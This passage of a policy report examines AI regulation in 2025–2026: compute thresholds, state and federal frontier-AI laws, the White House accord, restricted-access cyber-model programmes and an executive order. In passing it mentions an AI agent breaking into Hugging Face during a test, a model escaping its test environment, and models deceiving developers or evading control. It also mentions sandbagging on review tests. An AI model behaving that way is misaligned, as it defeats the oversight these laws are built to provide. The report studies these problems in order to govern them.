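Distillation, for example, adds little to the count of training computation. Suppose a strong model, the teacher, uses a trillion parameters per token and writes 100 billion tokens of answers to train a smaller model, the student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds only 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A student with 30 billion parameters, trained on those answers and 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, would total about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A recital to the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) includes the computation used to generate training data, but does not mention the computation that trained the teacher. New York's legislature tried to address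 this in a bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, can make a model much more capable with little computation. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it spent $294,000 turning its V3 model into R1, which reasons through a problem before answering. Training V3 had cost about $5.6 million. On problems from a well-known American mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, up from 39% for V3. The laws count reinforcement learning as training, but a computing operation used for it can evidently add much more ability than one used to train on text. Developers may also do it months after finishing the first version of a model.

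Thresholds based on training computation don't count the computation a model uses when it runs. When ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on abstract puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% on a standard budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Such a threshold would classify the model the same way in both cases. The person running the model decides how long it works on a problem, so the developer can't give the regulator a single figure for what it can do.

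Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes from problems like these that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain to support such rules. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of the criticism but would still use computation as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then test their capabilities to decide what precautions they need. A developer can estimate a model's training computation in advance, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a threshold exempts nearly every small company. A distilled model also needs a strong teacher, whose developer is probably above the threshold already.

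Heim and Koessler's position is the stronger one as long as regulators use the threshold to identify developers to watch. The threshold works badly if they assume that any model below it is safe. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is therefore an important part of the EU's design, and most American laws and bills have no equivalent.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess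 and reduce catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it uses the same computation and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

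Illinois's legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires safety audits. California and New York mostly rely on developers to describe their own precautions truthfully, whereas a competent, independent auditor can check whether a company does what it has published. California has since passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

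The revenue test protects small companies and universities, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would also escape the heaviest duties, even if it had one of the most capable models in the world. Such a laboratory resembles a company that keeps its best system to itself.

SB 53's record is hard to judge because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office need not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Other states have struggled to follow. Utah's HB 286, which would have used the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53, passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

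### Colorado's attempt to regulate uses

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems, regardless of model size, that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and similar matters. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most of those businesses also had to write impact assessments, tell people when AI was involved, and offer an appeal against an unfavourable decision. The law could apply to a landlord or hospital that had never trained a model.

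The law never took effect in that form. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

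Colorado's experience and the EU's delay suggest that broad rules on use are politically harder to keep than rules on a few large developers. Thousands of employers, lenders and landlords have a reason to object to broad rules, and each would have to learn an unfamiliar procedure. Frontier developers have more money for lobbying, but there are few of them and several already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Political durability is weak evidence of which kind of law does more good. Discrimination by ordinary businesses, for example, is a common harm that SB 53 does not address.

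### The federal bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Much of the argument in Congress is about whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text whose subjects included jobs, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have required developers of frontier models to disclose information about them and undergo a form of outside audit, and barred them from punishing whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in return, the draft would have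 blocked state laws on the development of AI for three years but not laws on its use. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

In July the same two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the three-year freeze. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

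| Tier | Trigger | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
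| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess safety continuously, with access to unredacted records |

The spending test brings the bill closer to regulating developers as companies, the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It covers a well-funded laboratory with modest sales, although one with no sales would stay in the lowest tier.

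The bill also contains an emergency power that California's law lacks. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The bill is a general law with an emergency access control, but that control is crude because it applies to the whole model and has no provision for approved users.

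As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the clause and objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

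After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan revised the plan. According to her summary of 19 November, the bill would now set a federal floor that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for mandatory frameworks in both parties, but predicts that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

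A floor would satisfy many of the bill's critics, but it would deny the industry what it most wanted from a federal law. Someone would also have to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. If New York requires a report within 72 hours and a federal rule allows more time but covers more kinds of incident, neither is stricter in every respect.

Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Its thresholds are set in dollars instead of computing operations. Training must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries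 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a flaw in the bill's definitions, which cover systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "structured testing", while the Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. Both these definitions and the AI Act's exemption for testing are based on the idea that danger begins at release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee both. Crowell & Moring note that the text leaves open whether these promises should become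 law "over time".

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the White House statement that followed, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will monitor their models by 31 December 2026. The monitoring is to include a process to keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

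The order of these deadlines is odd, since the auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, they may have to judge each company by its own standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

The promises may still have legal effects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. Cooperation also carries antitrust risk. The accord has its signatories meet regularly to set standards, and private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. A statute would give companies a much safer basis for agreeing on common precautions.

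The accord has the advantage of speed. The companies set their dates within ten weeks of signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. The accord covers most of the leading American developers and includes an external audit, which SB 53 does not require. Its value will depend on whether anyone outside the companies sees the auditors' findings.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's costs date from 2021 and concern high-risk uses, because the rules for general-purpose models did not exist yet. The Commission, which was trying to get its proposal adopted, expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European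 economy €31 billion over five years and that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system might pay up to €400,000.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they include. Much of the higher one is the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing. Researchers behind the Commission's supporting study replied that many companies already have one, and that only a small share of AI systems would be high-risk. Their criticism is fair, but a start-up selling its first recruitment tool may well have no quality management system to build on. The delay to the high-risk duties means no one will have real figures for some time.

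In the United States, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. CCIA represents technology companies and lobbies against state AI laws. Its figure is a forecast of economic growth and gives little information about what companies spend on compliance.

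None of these estimates fits rules for frontier developers, whose compliance costs are probably small relative to their budgets. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. If its audits and reports cost $30 million over that period, which is only a guess, that would be at most 0.3% of its spending. Developers would be hurt more if an auditor or official delayed a release. SB 53 doesn't require approval before a release, so it avoids most of this delay but also provides no chance to stop a dangerous model beforehand.

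### Outdated thresholds and missing tests

A compute threshold written into a statute goes out of date quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. A fixed threshold therefore covers more ordinary models each year, while better training methods let strong models stay below it. The first trend is perhaps a reason to raise the threshold, and the second a reason to lower it.

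The laws differ in how they can be updated. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California's technology department must recommend changes to the legislature every year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise its thresholds but apparently not lower them. Raising them would relieve companies as computing gets cheaper, but covering a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous would require another act of Congress.

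A bigger difficulty is that regulators may not know how to check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, argues that the framework's most important parts, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, since the licensed bodies would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted method exists for measuring either the benefits or the risk, so two competent auditors could easily disagree.

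Staffing may be just as limiting. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the capacity and independence of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. An access rule also requires expert staff, but they can focus on a few capabilities, while under a general law they have to assess whatever a developer might have overlooked.

### Reporting what nobody expected

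Incident reporting is probably the most useful requirement these laws have introduced. A regulator that receives reports from every large developer can notice when two of them have had the same problem, even if neither admits it in public. Representative Erin Houchin made this case for the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, arguing that a model's escape from its developer's test environment shouldn't remain secret.

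How much the regulator learns depends on the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself. Both would also require a report if a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Customer checks would not detect this deception, because there may be no customer involved.

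The EU has the broadest definition of a serious incident, which covers serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. An attack on one town's water supply could qualify, although it would be far too small to meet the American definitions of catastrophe. Under a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have signed, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and up to fifteen days for other cases.

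The code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation). American laws are narrower here. The FRONTIER Act would define catastrophic risk with a list that covers help with weapons or cyberattacks, serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. This definition would probably not cover a financial crash that AI trading systems caused without breaking any law or evading control. A law can therefore apply to every model above a threshold and still omit a danger its drafters didn't foresee.

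## Restricted-access programmes of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were already deciding which customers could use their strongest hacking tools while legislators argued about general laws. In June 2026, the US government claimed a role in those decisions. These programmes are the largest trial of AI access control so far, but they are less than a year old and most of the published results come from the companies that run them.

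### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than attackers can get. It is the alternative to withholding a hacking model from everyone, which would also keep it from defenders. A developer can promote low-risk tools to everyone, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and offer the most dangerous to only a few organisations.

The developer then has to choose which defenders get access. It wants organisations that many others depend on and that can be trusted to keep the model secure, but often these aren't the same organisations. A rural hospital or a water utility may badly need help, but an intruder could easily take over its account. The developer can instead give access to the company that makes the utility's controllers, or run the model itself and send the utility only the results, and Anthropic has tried both approaches.

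### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

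Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company chose most participants itself, though open-source maintainers could apply through another programme.

In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new members as mostly providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare, and companies whose software many others use. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members with this kind of reach makes sense for a small group, because one repair at a software supplier can protect thousands of its customers once they install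 it.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved organisations. But defenders may not need to use Mythos 5 directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can write their own requests, because they can try to steer the model towards an attack. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs. They couldn't ask it to write an attack, and a person had to approve each repair.

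This arrangement suits small organisations. A water utility with one IT employee doesn't need to know how to direct a hacking model, and an intruder who took over the account would get much less than the full model. But the intruder could still use the report's list of the utility's unrepaired flaws. The utility also needs source code to scan, and manufacturers of industrial controllers often don't provide theirs to customers.

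### Who qualifies and what they get

On 6 October Anthropic opened its newest Mythos models to applicants through three tiers of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's similar scheme began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber. It initially relied on automated identity checks, and OpenAI added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has tiers called Blue and Red. The table shows both companies' rules as of around the start of December.

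| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence required | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; organisations also give registration details and confirm basic security measures | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing work; staff background checks | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
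| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; examples of work the tier below blocks | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity checks and a description of the security work | Fewer refusals from models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation and its planned use | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; use of GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model |

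Beyond these standard terms, Anthropic considers separate applications from firms that want to use Claude to do security work for their customers. OpenAI requires further approval for its most advanced specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, even from organisations that already have Daybreak Red.

Anthropic makes its strongest models available in every tier and varies what people may do with them, whereas OpenAI's lower tier mainly relaxes the safeguards on less advanced models. A freelance researcher with Defense Access can therefore use the latest Mythos model for defensive work, while the same researcher with Daybreak Blue normally gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards. OpenAI's approach is simpler to enforce because it doesn't require distinguishing each defensive task from an offensive one. Anthropic's is more useful to defenders if its classifiers can make that distinction reliably,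 but the company warns that they still block some permitted work.

A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply evidence such as a client reference or a redacted report. A company's in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over each system will approve the tests in advance. Newcomers can qualify, but it is not especially easy for a talented tester who has just started a business.

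Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although Red Team applications were taking longer because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Specialized Access has no target response time because Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

The water utility in the earlier example could apply for Defense Access with its business details and a description of its engineer's work. That tier should be enough for checking whether a suspected flaw in a controller is real. If the engineer wanted to test the defences by attacking the plant's systems, the utility would apparently need Specialized Access, which Anthropic intends for systemically important infrastructure and says most operators don't need. A small town's utility might struggle to get it. An outside testing firm could do the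 work instead, but Anthropic requires the firm to get its own approval for the tier and for serving clients.

### Monitoring approved users

Organisations remain subject to controls after they are approved. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, unless the organisation has an exemption. Administrators must assign access to particular staff or projects, and if an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's developer console, all its projects there lose access until it is back within the limit. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

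Both companies have also made accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace the digital keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. It will stop accepting such long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual users of OpenAI's programme must pass a government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) check, and from September must also log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Someone who steals a password can't log in without that device. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply.

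OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off by default, so even approved users have to switch them on when they need them. It also forbids members to resell access or build it into products for customers. Anthropic permits some such products, but only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. These rules are a sensible response to the resellers that Anthropic accused of helping Chinese companies copy Claude, although a dishonest member could still share results secretly.

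Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their newer tiers in detail but don't give membership totals, so it's hard to tell how much of the security profession those tiers reach. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### Access for biologists

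Approval for security work relaxes only the safeguards on hacking, so virologists need a separate programme. By August, four months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists. Universities and biosafety committees could supply much of the proof such a programme needs about applicants, as they would in the tiered systems that Wybitul and NTI propose.

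Giving defenders a head start is a weaker argument for access in biology, because vaccines and other defences take much longer than software repairs. The main reason to give biologists access is that the safeguards would otherwise block useful research. Success will also be harder to measure, because biology has nothing as easy to count as a repaired software flaw.

### What defenders found and repaired

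Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in the about six weeks since the launch. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

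The update does not include a total for how many of these 10,000 the partners had repaired. Anthropic gave fuller figures for a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at independent security firms | 1,752 |
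| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The first four rows show that the model was usually right that a flaw existed, but overestimated the severity of many. The reported flaws are a slightly different group, because some maintainers asked for the model's findings before anyone had checked them.

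Only 14% of the reported flaws had been repaired. This was partly because Anthropic had sent many of the reports recently, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But the company acknowledges the more lasting problem that many maintainers are volunteers who already have too much to do. Some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

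The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 97 of the 1,596 flaws of every severity reported to open-source projects had been repaired, or about 6%. It also calculated that these repairs were less than 1% of all discoveries. That figure is misleading because it appears to compare repairs to open-source programs with the 10,000 flaws that partners found largely in their own software. Those partners have paid engineers and may have repaired a much larger share.

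In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, considers the small number of repairs strange, and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. His first point is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview did considerably better than earlier models, although those tests measured whole attacks and not just the search for flaws. His objection about the evidence is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish details of unrepaired flaws, but without them outsiders can't check its most impressive number.

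Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined it after five months. VulnCheck considers AI very useful for finding flaws, but reports many discrepancies in the data. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and the publication dates it listed for individual findings did not match when they had appeared. This makes it difficult to work out how quickly maintainers repaired flaws after May. A government that relied on such a programme could require regular, audited counts of flaws reported and repaired that do not reveal how the flaws work.

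Some of the best evidence of repairs comes from Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and repairing code, customers used it with the model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own software, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. The flaws may have been easier or less serious than those Mythos Preview found, but the comparison suggests that having people available to make repairs can matter as much as having the best model.

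In August, Anthropic shifted its support towards repair by setting up a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, to help organisations fix open-source software and automate more of that work. The credits pay for computation but not for volunteers' time, so they will help only if the model can do much of the checking and repair. Defenders clearly used the head start to find flaws, but it is still uncertain how much safer it made the software's users.

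### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is only five pages long, and the main provisions on access are in section 3:

- Clause (a) tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and become "covered frontier models".
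- Clause (b) creates a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.
- Clause (c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

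Under Trump's AI executive order, the government seeks 30 days of access to frontier models before their release to trusted partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day review period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

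The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers can decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find every risk. It warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

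Section 2 may matter more to ordinary defenders. It orders agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where the government and companies can coordinate the search for flaws and decide which repairs are most urgent. These measures address a problem Glasswing exposed, the shortage of people to make repairs. But the order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

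Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company that isn't chosen as a trusted partner therefore can't use the order to challenge the decision, though it might have a claim under another law.

### A framework that few have read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and discussed it with technology companies at the White House three days later. An official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

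*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the exemption for open models, which other outlets also reported. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the document. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not done so, and the document was still unpublished in mid-October.

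There is a good case for keeping part of the framework secret. If the government published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry officials most. However, the order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. Without revealing any test questions, the administration could publish which kinds of developer the framework covers, how long each step takes and how the administration chooses partners, so that companies would know what they were volunteering for.

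### Voluntary or a licence in practice

The administration maintains that developers take part voluntarily, and clause (c) supports this. No law makes it an offence to release a model without the review, and the order sets no penalty.

Critics point to a July CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was deciding which organisations could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report's claim that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval. The administration reportedly handled these approvals through Gold Eagle, a programme Anthropic describes as a coordinated effort to repair flaws. The White House again called participation voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

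Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* had warned in June that refusing to take part could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation, so participation might be close to mandatory. Ten days after signing the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. A developer that had seen this would have good reason to cooperate, regardless of clause (c).

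Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told *The Register* that the government could use its influence over partners against companies it dislikes. Anthropic's experience makes this worry credible. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was still unresolved in June.

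Critics who call the system licensing seem largely right about the highest level of access, because Anthropic's rules openly give the government a part in every Specialized Access review. The word is too strong for the whole system, since both companies offer access to individual defenders as well as large organisations, and the government's role is clearest at the highest level. The arrangement also lacks protections that a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, and calling it voluntary makes them easier to omit.

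### Who gains from the secrecy

The organisations that signed the September letter argue that an unpublished framework favours the largest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that the administration had previewed the framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company could prepare for the review months in advance, while a start-up might not learn that its model was covered until shortly before release.

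The exemption for open models reduces this disadvantage for some small developers. But a small developer can't rely on the exemption without knowing its exact terms, and one that sells access to a closed model may not benefit at all.

The companies that use the models face a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depend on which models they can use. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, while rival firms had to wait. Anthropic's October tiers opened the competition somewhat, but Glasswing's existing members moved directly into Specialized Access. To enter that tier, a newcomer must show that it tests critical systems and that the tier below blocks its work. Applying the same test to existing members at their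 next review would be fairer.

### Who is a trusted partner

The order does not define "trusted partner" or say how many there should be. Trusted partners get early use of models that competitors and attackers don't have, which could be very valuable. Yet in September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described uncertainty outside the administration about the programme. Companies can at least read Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions and apply to either developer, but approval from one doesn't count with the other. It is unclear whether such approval helps an organisation become a trusted partner.

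A water utility might simultaneously qualify as a customer in Anthropic's lowest tier, as critical infrastructure that agencies should help under section 2, and as a trusted partner under section 3. Nobody has explained publicly which route it should try first. Large companies can pay lawyers to find out, but a utility with one IT employee will probably wait for someone to contact it.

Foreign governments face similar uncertainty. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. But Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

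Some sharing has continued. On 1 December, Britain's AISI published results from tests of OpenAI's strongest models with the safeguards turned off. But Britain has a specialised institute and a long intelligence partnership with the United States, so other allies can't assume they would get the same access. A flaw in common software endangers every country that uses that software, and an ally that gets the model late may also learn late which of its systems need repair.

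The US government's latest safety announcements concern a different arrangement, the White House accord of September, under which companies check their own models. Crowell & Moring interpret the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny planned in June. CNA reported that officials and companies agreed deadlines on 3 December for the accord's audits and internal controls, but these do not settle who counts as a trusted partner. At the beginning of December, Anthropic was still reviewing Specialized Access applications with the government, so the accord had not ended the government's role in choosing who may use the company's most sensitive capabilities.

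## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government, for the first time, used export controls to cut off access to AI models that the public was already using. The order covered Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved organisations. Officials were worried about hacking, so the case shows what can happen when a government restricts a dangerous capability at short notice. But it is an imperfect test of access control because the order named two products and did not define the capability that made them dangerous.

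### From release to restoration

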